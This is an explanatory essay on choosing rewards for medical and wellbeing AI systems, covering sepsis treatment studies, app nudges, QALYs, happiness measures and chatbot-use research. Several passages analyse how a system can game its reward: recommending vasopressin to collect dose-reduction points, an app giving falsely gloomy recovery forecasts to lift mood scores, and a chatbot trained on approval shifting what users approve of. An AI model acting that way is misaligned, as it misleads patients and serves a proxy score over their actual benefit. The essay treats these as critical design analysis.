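Komorowski and colleagues reported that the AI Clinician's treatments had a higher estimated value than the doctors' treatments, and that mortality was lowest among patients whose actual doses matched its suggestions. They did not use the system to treat anyone. Doctors give the largest doses to the sickest patients, so a match can be a sign of mild illness. For example, mortality would also be low among patients whose treatment matched a rule of never giving either drug, because they would mostly be the least ill.

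*Guidelines for reinforcement learning in healthcare* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2019), which Komorowski co-wrote, advises readers to ask whether the system had access to all the information that doctors used, whether it would behave as intended in practice, and how many patients the estimate is actually based on. That number can shrink quickly. If a doctor had an even chance of agreeing with the system in each of 18 blocks, only one patient in 262,144 would have received the recommended treatment throughout. Statistical methods can make some use of partial matches, but a database of 17,083 patients may still provide little evidence about a long and unusual course of treatment.

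Jeter and colleagues (2019) examined the doses the AI Clinician would have given individual patients over time and questioned whether they made clinical sense. A reward for survival alone discourages abrupt changes of dose only if the records show that such changes kill. Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2019) responded in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* with more detail about their method, which they thought was needed partly because the work bridges two very different academic communities. Imperial College London's *AI doctor could boost chance of survival for sepsis patients* announced a plan to trial the system in UK hospitals. *Artificial intelligence in health care* calls the system a proof of concept.

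### Points for getting better

Rewarding signs of recovery during treatment is one way to avoid waiting 90 days for a result. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Sepsis Treatment*, Raghu and colleagues (2017) gave 15 points if a patient survived intensive care and −15 if the patient died. After each block of time, they also gave points for a fall in the SOFA score, a combined rating of failure in six organ systems from 0 to 24, and for a fall in lactate, which builds up in the blood when tissues are short of oxygen.

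In this reward, each one-point fall in the SOFA score added 0.125. A change in lactate could contribute up to 2, on a curve that flattens for large changes. A fall of 1 millimole per litre added about 1.5, as much as a 12-point drop in the SOFA score, which is half of the whole scale. Few doctors would state such a trade-off at the bedside. The designers may have wanted only to give the algorithm a quick and informative signal, but the numbers still determine which trade-offs it learns to make.

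A later sepsis study, *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment*, argues for positive rewards whenever a patient's "wellbeing" improves, and measures the improvement with criteria for diagnosing sepsis. Those criteria don't measure well-being under any of the three theories. A sedated patient whose blood tests are improving is getting healthier, which will probably be good for her later, but the tests don't measure pain, fear or what she wants.

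Intermediate rewards can also harm health. Gottesman and colleagues warn that a system rewarded only for reaching a blood-pressure target might give too much vasopressor and cause long-term damage. Doctors have traditionally targeted a mean arterial pressure above 65 mmHg, but *Artificial intelligence in health care* reports growing evidence that no single target suits every patient with sepsis.

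### When to start vasopressin

The most prominent recent study combines survival with several such signs. In *Optimal Vasopressin Initiation in Septic Shock*, Kalimouttou, Kennedy and colleagues (2025) asked when doctors should add vasopressin, a second vasopressor, for patients already receiving norepinephrine. In the study, known as OVISS, they trained a system on the records of 3,608 patients from five Californian hospitals. Every hour, for up to 120 hours, the system could start vasopressin or hold off. The Bottom Line, a critical-care review site, lists the points in its appraisal, *OVISS*.

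| Event | Points |
|---|---|
| Death in hospital | −20 |
| Each hour survived | +1 |
| Lower lactate over the next six hours | +1 |
| Blood pressure back to at least 65 within four hours | +1 |
| Lower SOFA score over the next six hours | +3 |
| Lower norepinephrine dose over the next four hours | +1 |

The Bottom Line calls these values apparently arbitrary and gives an example. A patient who moves to an ordinary ward after 24 hours scores 24 for survival, and a patient who dies in intensive care after 44 hours also scores 24 (44 − 20). With the discount factor of 0.99 per hour, the patient who died scores slightly higher, at about 23 compared with 21 for the patient who recovered, because the late penalty counts for less.

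Murray, Bauer and colleagues (2026) point out in *ABC’S of AI* that small rewards can also add up to more than the penalty for a death. A single hour can earn up to 7 points, so three excellent hours can outweigh the 20-point penalty. Death also ends the hourly points, so an early death loses far more than 20 points. But recovery ends them too, because the records stop once a patient has left intensive care or been off norepinephrine for 12 hours.

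Starting vasopressin can earn the points for a lower norepinephrine dose almost directly, whether or not the patient benefits, because vasopressin raises blood pressure and so lets doctors reduce norepinephrine. This may partly explain why the system recommended vasopressin so often. In records of 10,217 patients from 227 other hospitals, it would have started the drug in 87% of patients, whereas doctors did so in 31%. It would also have started vasopressin at a lower norepinephrine dose, with a median of 0.20 micrograms per kilogram per minute, compared with 0.37 for doctors.

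Kalimouttou and colleagues estimated the value of these recommendations by reweighting the old records, giving more weight to patients whose doctors had acted as the system would have. The system's rule earned a higher estimated reward overall and on every component, including mortality. The odds of dying in hospital were 19% lower when treatment agreed with the rule (95% confidence interval 9% to 27%). Death matters in its own right, so this result doesn't depend on accepting the points in the table. Agreement was also associated with lower odds of needing kidney replacement therapy, but not with any difference in mechanical ventilation.

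The result is still fragile. When vasopressin was both recommended and given, doctors started it in the hour the rule recommended in only 14% of cases. An unrecorded factor that raised both the chance of agreement and the risk of the outcome by a modest 46% could explain the whole association, and the records lacked basic facts such as the source of the infection. Murray and colleagues treat the larger benefit in OVISS with caution because pooled trials of vasopressin and similar drugs found a relative risk of death of 0.95 (confidence interval 0.87 to 1.04). VASSPR, a randomized trial described in *Protocol and Statistical Analysis Plan for the Vasopressin for Septic Shock*, compares starting vasopressin at norepinephrine-equivalent doses of 0.1 and 0.4. It can test the general advice to start earlier, but not the hour-by-hour rule.

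The most informative check for a reward designer was the one in which Kalimouttou and colleagues gave every component the same weight. The results were no longer statistically significant. Murray and colleagues note that equal weights give death even less influence on the total reward, so this result isn't necessarily evidence against a system meant mainly to improve survival. They propose the opposite check, in which the smaller rewards can never add up to more than the penalty for death.

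Zhao's test of a reward is whether small changes in its weights lead to a different decision rule. Losing statistical significance is weaker evidence of such a change than a reversed recommendation, so OVISS doesn't clearly fail this test, but it also doesn't show that its rule holds under a reasonable change of weights. Zhao also wants each study to list every component of the reward with its scale and timing, name the people who chose the reward, and give the evidence linking any surrogate to patient benefit.

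His advice to enforce hard clinical exclusions as rules rather than large penalties also applies to OVISS. The Bottom Line notes that OVISS's training method could favour actions that doctors had never taken in a given state, with no penalty for doing so. A rule could block those actions or pass the decision to a doctor. Even with such a rule, the reward would measure only what happened in hospital. Kalimouttou and colleagues had no data on how well survivors could later think or look after themselves.

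### Brushing teeth and buying food

Everyday care poses a different problem, because the benefit to health may be years away and the patient can delete the app tomorrow. Oralytics is an app that sends messages to encourage people to brush their teeth. Trella, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Design For An Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm Supporting Oral Self-Care*, planned for it to decide before each morning and evening session, over 70 days, whether to send one. An electronic toothbrush supplies the score, which they define as

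brushing quality = the smaller of 180 and (seconds of brushing − seconds of excessive pressure)

The cap stops the app from encouraging people to brush for too long. At three minutes, it is still a minute longer than dentists recommend, so the third minute earns as much as the first. The designers also considered including how evenly people brush the four quarters of the mouth, but left this out because the sensor data were available for only about 82% of pilot sessions. Someone who brushed only one quarter of the mouth for three minutes could therefore get a perfect score.

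The algorithm has a further limitation. It considers only the immediate reward, because Trella and colleagues did not expect enough data to teach it the long-term effects of its messages. On its own, it would ignore the risk that people stop responding. They therefore subtracted a cost from brushing quality whenever the app sent a message in circumstances where annoyance was likely:

- ξ₁, if the person had been brushing well and had received messages at more than about half of the sessions in the past week;
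- ξ₂, if the person had received messages at more than about 80% of those sessions, however well they brushed.

Both ξ₁ and ξ₂ are in seconds of brushing. Trella and colleagues chose them by simulating trials of 72 people with different values of each, then comparing the results for the average person and for the person at the 25th percentile of brushing. Using zero for both gave the worst results in every simulated setting. For the person at the 25th percentile, ξ₁ = 0 was best, since poor brushers almost never met the condition for it to apply. The team planned to use 100 for both as a compromise between the groups and the settings.

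These simulations support having some penalty more strongly than they support setting it at 100. The underlying records came from 13 people who had received no messages, so the designers had to assume how people would respond. They also made the simulated users less responsive under exactly the conditions that trigger the penalties, so it is unsurprising that the penalties helped. A good brusher who has had many messages triggers both penalties of 100, for a total of 200. A message can add at most 180 seconds of brushing, so in theory the combined penalty rules out messaging that person.

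The team later ran Oralytics in a clinical trial, described in *A Deployed Online Reinforcement Learning Algorithm In An Oral Health Clinical Trial* (2024). The paper resamples the trial's data to examine the algorithm's design, and mentions a second phase with a control group, planned for 2025. Resampling can help show whether the algorithm learned from its users, but not whether it made their teeth healthier.

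Annoyance counts in this reward only because it may reduce later brushing. By the designers' target, a patient who resented every message but kept brushing would be a complete success. A hedonist would subtract something for the resentment itself.

LowSalt4Life 2 is a trial for people with high blood pressure. Its app can notify participants when they arrive at a grocery shop or restaurant, to encourage them to choose food with less salt. The team had trouble finding a quick measure of this behaviour. Gonzalez, Abbott and colleagues (2025) explain in *Practical considerations when designing an online learning algorithm* that the team rejected questions about food choices because answering them is a burden, many answers would be missing, and the rest might be inaccurate. Laboratory tests of sodium could not give a result soon after each visit. The team instead based the reward on whether the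 participant opens the app within 30 minutes, which the phone records automatically.

Early in the trial, the designers considered opening the app a good proxy, since a participant may open it to look up a low-salt dish, but they expected the proxy to get worse if the intervention worked. By the final month, a participant who has learned which foods to choose may no longer need the app. Notifications would then no longer lead her to open it, and the algorithm might stop sending reminders that still helped her. Gonzalez and colleagues accepted this because fewer notifications also mean less annoyance. The algorithm could also keep sending reminders that don't help, since someone may open the app every time and still order salty soup.

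The team keeps the reward separate from the aim of the trial, which is to compare the sodium intake of people who do and don't receive the notifications. The sodium measurements can therefore be used to check the proxy, and the team plans to study how suitable it was.

### Quality-adjusted life years

Health economists already combine length and quality of life in one measure, the *quality-adjusted life year*, or QALY. They multiply each year of life by a weight for the quality of health in that year. Full health has a weight of 1 and death 0, and some methods allow negative weights for states that people consider worse than death.

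The weights come from asking people to make hypothetical choices. In a *time trade-off*, an interviewer asks how many years in full health would be as good as ten years in a given state of illness. Someone who answers seven gives that state a weight of 0.7. In a *standard gamble*, the person chooses between living in that state for certain and a treatment that brings either full health or immediate death. If she is indifferent when the chance of full health is 70%, the weight is also 0.7. Health services usually describe a patient's state with a short questionnaire, such as the EQ-5D, which covers mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. They then look up a weight for that state, derived from the general public's answers to questions like these.

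Suppose the public weights life on Rosa's stronger drug at 0.7 and life on the milder one at 0.95. The stronger drug then gives 5 × 0.7 = 3.5 QALYs and the milder one 4 × 0.95 = 3.8, so a system that maximized QALYs would recommend the milder drug.

As a reward, the QALY has a real advantage over the points in the sepsis studies. Each month of life would earn a twelfth of that month's weight, and a death would cost whatever the patient could still have expected. Nobody would need to invent a penalty of 15, 20 or 100 points. But a hospital would have to predict years of life that its records don't cover. The sum also assumes that a month in a given state is worth the same whenever it comes, the assumption that Velleman's rising and declining lives put in doubt. And the questionnaire asks about health, so Rosa's friendships count only if illness keeps her from her usual activities. (Economists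 have proposed a broader unit based on life satisfaction, the WELLBY, for public policy.)

The most serious objection concerns disability. If life with paraplegia has a weight of 0.7, then giving a person with paraplegia ten more years of life yields 7 QALYs, while giving the same ten years to someone in full health yields 10. A health service that maximized QALYs would save the person in full health first. In 1987 the philosopher John Harris called this double jeopardy, because a person who already has the misfortune of a disability also gets lower priority for life-saving care. Disabled people also often rate their own lives higher than the public imagines, so the weights may be too low as well as unfair in their effects.

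Defenders reply that a weight describes a state of health, not the worth of a person, and that the same weights give credit to treatments that help disabled people. Asking disabled people themselves for the weights creates a dilemma. If paraplegic people rate their health at 0.95, saving their lives counts for nearly as much as saving anyone else's, but a cure adds only 0.05 a year instead of the 0.3 it would add under the public's weight. Another proposal, the *equal value of life years gained*, counts every added year at the same weight for everyone. This removes the discount on disabled people's survival, but it also ignores whether a drug's extra years are comfortable or miserable, which is most of what Rosa wants to know.

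The objection also applies to a system that advises one patient and never ranks her against another, because the weights can change its advice. Suppose the stronger drug's side effects took only 0.15 off the weight. Rosa would then get 5 × 0.80 = 4.0 QALYs from it and 4 × 0.95 = 3.8 from the milder one, so the system would recommend the stronger drug. Now suppose she also had a disability that lowered both weights by 0.3. The totals would be 5 × 0.50 = 2.5 and 4 × 0.65 = 2.6, so the system would recommend the milder drug, which gives her one year less to live. The recommendation would change solely because the system counted each of her years as worth less, even if she considered them as good as anyone's.

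US law restricts some uses of QALYs. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare from using a QALY threshold, or any similar measure that discounts the value of a life because of disability, to decide coverage or payment. It also forbids a federally created research institute to use a cost-per-QALY threshold to establish which care is cost-effective or recommended. A 2024 federal rule on disability discrimination covers organizations that receive federal health funding. They may not use a tool that discounts the value of extending life because of disability to deny people treatment or give them unequal access to it. The rule doesn't ban research with QALYs, but a hospital whose learning system steered life-extending care away from disabled patients could well violate it.

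### Learning what one patient would trade

Rosa's weights may differ from the public's. Suppose she would give up only one year in ten to be rid of the side effects. Her weight for life on the stronger drug is then 0.9. That makes the stronger drug worth 4.5 QALYs, compared with 3.8 for the milder one, so the recommendation reverses.

A system only needs to know whether her weight is above or below 0.76, where five years at her weight equal 3.8 and the two drugs are equally good. Above that figure the stronger drug is better for her, and below it the milder one. *Linear Fitted-Q Iteration with Multiple Reward Functions* (Lizotte, Bowling and Murphy, 2012) extends this idea to sequences of decisions. It presents an algorithm that finds the best action for every possible weighting of the outcomes at once, and applies it to data from a schizophrenia trial, where drugs that relieve symptoms can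 also cause weight gain. Unless the recommendation is the same for every plausible weighting, a doctor could then show a patient where it changes and ask which side of that point she is on.

Other methods infer the trade-off from behaviour. *Estimation and Optimization of Composite Outcomes* (Luckett et al., 2021) uses the treatments doctors chose to estimate how much each outcome matters to different patients, assuming that doctors tend to choose well for the individual. Patients don't have to answer difficult questions, but the estimates can reflect doctors' habits rather than patients' values.

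A patient's own behaviour is ambiguous as well. *Modeling Mobile Health Users as Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Shin, Swaroop and colleagues, 2023) models a patient who decides each day whether to do exercises for an injured shoulder. Her choice depends on the burden of each session, the value of recovery, the chance that a session brings progress, and how heavily she discounts the future. The app gets its own reward, +1 when she exercises and −1 when she doesn't. It can try to make a session feel easier or quitting feel worse, draw her attention to the future, or show her how much progress she is making.

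Suppose a patient values recovery at 10 and the burden of each exercise session at 1. She correctly believes that a session has a 60% chance of moving her one step forward, and her discount factor is 0.9. When she is four steps from recovery, the exercises are worth doing under the model. At five steps, recovery has a discounted value of about 4.8 and the expected sessions have a discounted burden of about 5.7, so she stops, without having made any factual error. The app still loses a point for every day she rests, which gives it an incentive to make quitting feel worse.

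The app also cannot tell from her refusal alone why she refused. Another patient might stop at the same point because she wrongly doubts that the exercises work, and a third because she gives almost no thought to next month. Accurate information would help the patient who doubts the exercises. A less painful exercise might help the patient who has weighed the burden and found it too great, or it might help to leave her alone. Shin and colleagues assume that the user and the app share the goal of long-term change, and ask in their conclusion which questions, cognitive tasks or sensor readings could reveal what drives a particular user.

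Zhao recommends reporting the best available combinations of outcomes, instead of a single weighted score, when combining the outcomes would require a contested trade-off. Rosa would then see five years with nausea next to four years without it, before any system converted them into scores of 3.5 and 3.8.

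## Happiness: how people feel and how they rate their lives

Rosa has to predict how bad her nausea would be to weigh five years with it against four years without it, and she would probably rely on her memory of earlier illness. Memory is an unreliable record of how people felt. Psychologists therefore distinguish *experienced* happiness, which is how a person feels from moment to moment, from *remembered* happiness, which is how good or bad she later judges an episode to have been. They treat life satisfaction as a third kind, *evaluated* happiness. A system might treat the same patient differently depending on which of the three it was rewarded for.

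### Measuring each kind of happiness

The most direct measure of experienced happiness is *experience sampling*, in which people report how they feel at that moment when their phones prompt them at random times. The answers hardly depend on memory, but people skip some prompts, quite possibly in their busiest or worst hours. In the *day reconstruction method*, which the psychologist Daniel Kahneman helped introduce in 2004, people divide the previous day into episodes, such as breakfast or the journey to work, and rate how they felt in each. Researchers then weight each rating by the length of the episode.

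Measuring remembered happiness takes one question after the event, such as how unpleasant an operation was overall. Life satisfaction can also be measured with one question. A common British version is "Overall, how satisfied are you with your life nowadays?", answered from 0 to 10. Like the weekly questionnaire in HeartSteps, life-satisfaction ratings would give a daily app little to learn from. If the blood-pressure patient rated his life once a month, the birth of a grandchild could easily move the score more than all the app's decisions.

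Experienced and evaluated happiness can differ for years. In 2010 the economist Andreas Knabe and colleagues compared employed and unemployed people in Germany. The unemployed were much less satisfied with their lives and enjoyed similar activities less. But they spent more of the day on activities that people enjoy more than working, so the two groups felt about equally good over a whole day. Finding people work would therefore earn a job centre's system little reward if the reward were based on their average mood, but a lot if it were based on their life satisfaction.

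### Choosing the longer pain

Of two treatments, one can be better for experienced happiness and the other for remembered happiness. In *When More Pain Is Preferred to Less* (Kahneman, Fredrickson and colleagues, 1993), 32 male students went through two painful trials. In the short trial, each student held one hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds. In the long trial, he held the other hand in 14 °C water for 60 seconds, then kept it there for another 30 while the water warmed by about one degree. The order of the trials varied. Throughout both trials, each student turned a dial to rate his discomfort from 0 to 14.

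After 60 seconds, average discomfort was about 8.4 in both trials. In the long trial it then fell by an average of 2.65 points, so the last half-minute still hurt, though less. The students expected a third trial and could choose which of the first two to repeat. Twenty-two of the 32 chose the long one. Of the 21 students whose discomfort fell by at least two points as the water warmed, 17 chose the long trial, compared with five of the other 11.

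On average the students knew which trial had lasted longer, but this barely affected their choice. They remembered the long trial as less uncomfortable overall. Kahneman and colleagues had found similarly in other work that the average of how people felt at the worst moment and at the end predicts their memory of an episode fairly well, and that its duration adds little. In an earlier study, patients rated their discomfort every minute during a colonoscopy (an examination of the bowel with a flexible camera). The procedures took between 4 and 69 minutes, but duration had no significant effect on how bad the patients later judged them to be.

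In another of the earlier studies, people judged how unpleasant episodes were from someone else's discomfort ratings, taken every five minutes. They considered the series 2, 5, 8, 4 much less unpleasant than 2, 5, 8, although it includes the same discomfort plus five more minutes of it. A system choosing between these two procedures would get the following scores, where lower is better.

| What the reward penalizes | 2, 5, 8 | 2, 5, 8, 4 | Choice |
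|---|---|---|---|
| Total discomfort at the time | 15 | 19 | Shorter |
| Average discomfort at the time | 5 | 4.75 | Longer |
| Remembered discomfort (average of worst and last) | 8 | 6 | Longer |

In the cold-water experiment, a system that minimized total discomfort would pick the short trial for everyone, while one that minimized remembered discomfort would pick the long trial for most of the students. Life satisfaction wouldn't help choose between the trials, because half a minute in cold water doesn't change how anyone rates their life.

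The average mood rating in the middle row of the table leaves out how long an experience lasts, just as memory does. An app that rewards average mood can therefore raise its score by adding a mildly unpleasant stretch to a very unpleasant treatment. This flaw is the easiest in the table to overlook, because the measure uses only ratings made at the time and a designer might think it safe from the distortions of memory.

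Kahneman and colleagues call the students' choice a mistake. They doubt that anyone who had just finished 60 seconds at 14 °C would choose 30 more seconds in slowly warming water over a dry towel. The choice is less simple for doctors. In *More pain or less?*, Broome (1996) asks whether doctors who have to cause pain should prolong it to make the end milder, so that patients suffer more but judge the whole episode less bad. Memory can also affect health. In a later randomized trial by Donald Redelmeier, Joel Katz and Kahneman, doctors briefly left the colonoscope still at the end of some examinations, which was uncomfortable but less painful than what came before. Those patients remembered the procedure as less unpleasant and were somewhat more likely to return for another.

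If a better memory of the procedure brings patients back for later tests that can prevent cancer, the extra minutes may be worthwhile even when judged only by experienced happiness, because cancer causes far more pain than a colonoscopy. A patient who will never need another colonoscopy gains only a slightly better memory from the extra pain, so the doctor could reasonably ask beforehand whether she wants the extra minutes.

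Apps that ask users to rate a session when it ends measure remembered happiness. A physiotherapy app trained on such ratings might learn to finish every session with an easy exercise. That may do no harm, but it would raise the ratings even if the rest of the session hurt as much as before.

### Happiness and expectations

Even accurate ratings of momentary mood depend on more than what happens to a person. In 2014 the neuroscientist Robb Rutledge and colleagues published *A Computational and Neural Model of Momentary Subjective Well-Being*. Participants chose repeatedly between a certain amount of money and a gamble, and after every few choices they rated how happy they were at that moment. Their total winnings explained the ratings poorly. A better explanation combined what they had recently expected with how the results had compared:

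happiness = w₀ + w₁ × certain rewards + w₂ × expected values + w₃ × surprises

The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ measure how strongly each item affects mood, and w₀ is the person's baseline. Each item is a sum over past choices in which older choices count for less. The expected value of a gamble is its average result, and the surprise is the actual result minus that average. With an equal chance of winning £1 or nothing, the expected value is 50p, so winning £1 is a surprise of +50p and winning nothing is a surprise of −50p. The model also fitted the ratings of 18,420 people who played a version of the game on their phones.

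In this model, a system can improve someone's mood without improving anything else. Suppose a physiotherapy app tells a patient how far she will be able to walk in a month, and she believes it. She will in fact manage 600 metres, and the weights, invented for this example, are w₂ = 0.3 and w₃ = 0.6 for every hundred metres. An accurate forecast adds 0.3 × 6 + 0.6 × 0 = 1.8 points to her mood on the day of the test, while a forecast of 200 metres adds 0.3 × 2 + 0.6 × 4 = 3.0. An app rewarded for her mood would therefore receive two-thirds more reward for the low forecast, although her leg is no better.

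The trick works whenever w₃ is larger than w₂ and the app asks about her mood after the test. If it asks while she is still waiting, only the expectation counts, and the gloomy forecast adds 0.6, compared with 1.8 for the accurate one. An app that surveyed patients during the wait would therefore do best by promising too much, so the designers' choice of when to ask would determine whether the app gained from forecasts that were too gloomy or too hopeful.

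The evidence for the model comes from small gambles whose odds the players could see, so it provides little information about how strongly, or for how long, a false medical forecast would affect mood. Patients may also learn to discount gloomy forecasts after receiving several, but a clinic with new patients every month could not rely on that, because new patients would be hearing their first. Lowering expectations is sometimes honest, and someone who expects to run a week after surgery is better off knowing the truth. But a reward based on mood gives an app equal credit for correcting false hope and for making patients needlessly pessimistic. Designers can instead treat accuracy as a constraint, by requiring the app's forecasts to match the recoveries of similar patients.

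### Would a better mood be enough?

A strict hedonist could object that the gloomy forecast did the patient good if it made her happier on balance, and that its falsehood matters only if it later causes unhappiness. Critics usually reply that most people would refuse Nozick's experience machine, so they must care about more than feelings.

Experiments have weakened that inference. In 2010 the philosopher Felipe De Brigard asked students to imagine learning that they had lived their lives so far inside such a machine, and to choose between staying and returning to reality. When he told them nothing about their real lives, 46% chose to stay, compared with 50% when he said they were really multimillionaire artists in Monaco and 87% when he said they were really in a maximum-security prison. If contact with reality mattered to people as much as the usual refusals suggest, many more should have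 chosen to leave in the first two versions. De Brigard attributes the results to *status quo bias*, a preference for the life one already has, which would lead people to refuse the machine in Nozick's version and stay in it in De Brigard's.

In a 2014 study by Dan Weijers, most participants also rejected the machine in Nozick's version, but many gave irrelevant reasons, such as the fear that it would break down. When he asked what would be best for a stranger, in a version designed to remove status quo bias, the answers divided almost evenly. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven reported in 2018 that people were more willing to take a pill with similar effects than to plug into a machine, so the machinery itself seems to explain some of the resistance.

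Hedonism still needs a defense. Slightly more than half of De Brigard's students left for a reality they knew nothing about, which is hard to explain if they cared only about feelings and had no reason to expect better ones outside. The hedonist can answer that people want many things that don't make their own lives better, so a choice about the machine shows what they value but not necessarily what is good for them. That answer is consistent, but it creates a problem for anyone designing a reward, because designers rely on patients' choices to find out what is good for them, as when Rosa says how many years she would give up for comfort. A designer who disregards choices whenever they conflict with mood is assuming that hedonism is true.

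These studies are of limited use for setting weights, because nobody can work out from "46% would stay" how much mood should count relative to truth. They suggest that people disagree about how important truth is to a good life, and that their answers change with the wording of the question.

### When two people answer 7

Adding up mood and life-satisfaction scores raises another problem. In *The Sad Truth about Happiness Scales* (2019), the economists Timothy Bond and Kevin Lang argue that the answers only rank levels of happiness. An 8 is better than a 5 and a 5 is better than a 2, but the questionnaire does not establish that the two steps are equally large.

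Suppose every patient at one clinic rates their happiness 5, while at another half answer 2 and half answer 8. Both clinics average 5. If happiness really grows with the square of the answer, so that steps near the top are larger, the first clinic scores 25 and the second scores (4 + 64)/2 = 34. If it grows with the square root, so that steps near the bottom are larger, the first scores 2.24 and the second scores (1.41 + 2.83)/2 = 2.12. All three scales keep the answers in the same order, but they rank the clinics differently.

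Such rescaling can reverse the ranking of two groups unless one of them has at least as large a share of its members above every point on the scale. Neither clinic meets this condition, because the first has a larger share above 4 (everyone, compared with half at the second), but the second has a larger share above 6 (half, compared with nobody at the first). Bond and Lang examined nine well-known areas of happiness research. In each, the data did not meet the condition, and a rescaling that they considered plausible reversed the standard result. Such comparisons matter most when governments put a price on a point of life satisfaction.

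An app for a single patient doesn't have to compare people, but it still has to add up ratings from different days. Two days at 5 have the same total as a day at 2 and a day at 8. If a hard walk left the patient sore and miserable on Saturday but elated on Sunday, whether the app should recommend the walk would again depend on whether the designers squared the ratings, took their square roots or left them unchanged.

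Caspar Kaiser and Andrew Oswald replied to this kind of scepticism in 2022, in *The Scientific Value of Numerical Measures of Human Feelings*. They used about 700,000 observations, collected over four decades, from surveys that followed people in Germany, Britain and Australia. People who gave low ratings to their job, home, partner or health were more likely to leave the job, move house, separate or go to hospital afterwards. A single rating of feelings predicted these events better than a combined set of economic and social facts about the person. The relationship was roughly linear, so a fall from 8 to 7 raised the chance of leaving by about as much as a fall from 4 to 3.

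This is good evidence that the ratings carry information, and it makes extreme rescalings less believable. It doesn't prove that each step on the scale is the same change in happiness. The chance of quitting a job may rise unevenly with misery, for instance because the most miserable workers can't afford to leave, and an uneven scale could then produce a straight line by accident.

People also use the same scale in different ways. In the 2023 working paper *Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being*, Daniel Benjamin and colleagues correct for this by adding calibration questions that should have the same answer for everyone, such as how dark a shape on the screen is. Suppose Ann rates three shapes 4, 6 and 8, and Ben rates the same shapes 5, 6 and 7. Ben seems to use a narrower part of the scale, so if he rates his life 7, Ann's equivalent is 8. Among about 3,350 online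 participants, scale use varied considerably and was correlated with demographic characteristics. Correcting for it changed some of the standard results.

The method assumes that Ben is as cautious when rating his life as he is when rating shapes. It also doesn't answer Bond and Lang's original objection, because it converts Ben's scale to Ann's without showing that the steps on Ann's scale are equal. A designer can check how much this matters by running the learning algorithm on the raw ratings, their squares and their square roots. If the app makes the same recommendations each time, the choice of scale is harmless.

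### Reading well-being from behaviour

If unhappy people tend to leave, perhaps a system could infer their feelings from their behaviour instead of asking them. Companies already have behavioural data, and using it avoids some of the problems with rating scales. One approach estimates emotions from faces, voices or heart rate. In *Teleology-Driven Affective Computing*, Yin, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out that outward expressions are unreliable because people hide their feelings to follow social norms or avoid judgement. They want emotional AI to aim at long-term well-being instead of recognizing momentary feelings.

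Another approach is to analyse what people write. According to Axios' *How Claude became an emotional support bot* (2025), the AI company Anthropic found that users who came to its chatbot Claude with personal matters often expressed more positive feelings as the conversation went on. Such a change could mean that Claude had helped them, or that people tend to end conversations politely. In either case it covers the length of a chat and leaves out the rest of the evening. (Training a chatbot on users' approval adds a further risk, that the system changes what they approve of.)

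The simplest behavioural signal is how much people use a product. Four recent studies of chatbots allow usage to be compared with well-being, and their results conflict.

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week trial by the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI. The researchers asked 981 people to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. They randomly assigned participants to use text, a neutral voice or a more emotionally expressive voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or whatever they chose. People who spent more time with the chatbot each day were lonelier, saw less of other people and depended more on the chatbot at the end of the trial, even after the researchers adjusted for each person's starting levels.

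But the participants decided how long to talk, so this part of the result is a correlation. Lonely people may talk for longer. The trial also had no group without a chatbot. Its clearest causal result about usage is that people talked for longer with the expressive voice than with text, an average of 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4. Both voices were associated with slightly less loneliness than text, but only after adjusting for time spent. Since the voices affected that time, the adjusted figure is not a clean estimate of the effect of giving someone a voice chatbot.

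Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Interaction with AI Companions and Psychological Well-being*, surveyed 1,131 American users of Character.AI, a service on which people talk to invented characters. More intense use was associated with higher well-being, the reverse of what the ChatGPT trial might suggest. But users who named companionship as their main purpose had lower well-being, especially if they used the service intensely or disclosed a lot about themselves. The researchers did not randomly assign how people used the service, and people with few friends were more likely to seek companionship from it, so low well-being may have preceded the chatbot use.

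Users are also hard to sort by purpose. Only 12% chose companionship as their main purpose, but 51% described their chatbot in words such as "friend" or "partner", and 93% of those who shared their chats had at least one conversation that the researchers classified as companionship. A system meant to separate good use from bad would have to choose among these definitions. *Living with AI Companions* (2026), which surveyed 439 chatbot users twice, links greater engagement to less time with people in person, and that in turn to lower well-being. This study, too, is observational.

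The strongest evidence on whether AI use causes loneliness comes from an experiment in which people stopped using it. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 625 regular ChatGPT users in the United States, most of whom used it mainly for practical tasks. They were randomly assigned to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day, and a browser extension blocked 36 web addresses. The 14-day group became less lonely than the one-day group, by 0.10 standard deviations (a measure of how much people differ from one another), and met more people in person. Some described asking relatives or colleagues for recipes and ideas they would otherwise have got from AI.

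Mood and broader psychological well-being showed no significant change. The researchers had chosen the sample size to detect effects of at least 0.3 standard deviations, so they could have missed a small improvement or decline in mood. Another weakness is uneven dropout, since 86% of the 14-day group completed the final survey, compared with 74% of the other group, although correcting for this gave similar results. The result most relevant to using logs as a proxy is that the time people said they had spent with AI each day did not predict how much less lonely they became without it. People who had held an account for longer benefited more.

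Anthropic's *Wellbeing and AI use* (2026) concludes that how people approach AI is more closely linked to their well-being than how much they use Claude. According to Anews' *Intentional Claude users report higher well-being, Anthropic study finds* (2026), Anthropic surveyed 2,192 users in March and 624 of them again in September. Time spent, number of conversations and length of membership had almost no relationship with well-being. Even the heaviest 1% of users showed no sign of lower well-being, according to HuffPost Greece's *Οι νέοι νιώθουν λιγότερο ικανοί μέσα σε έξι μήνες*.

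People who said they used AI deliberately and felt in control of it reported higher well-being. The Chinese site Huxiu reports in *有了AI之后，你过得更好了吗？* (2026) that the strongest correlation, between deliberate use and self-knowledge, was 0.36. That accounts for about 13% of the variation between people. Both measures are self-reported, so someone who likes to think of herself as purposeful may score high on both.

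Diario TI's *Anthropic* lists other weaknesses in the survey. All the participants were Claude users and paid volunteers, and the company wrote its own questions instead of using validated scales. People who had cut down on Claude were also more likely to skip the second survey. If some of them had cut down because it was making them unhappy, the follow-up would have missed part of the harm.

| Study | Assigned at random | Amount of use and well-being |
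|---|---|---|
| Fang and colleagues | Text or voice, and topic | More daily time went with more loneliness |
| Zhang and colleagues | Nothing | More intense use went with higher well-being |
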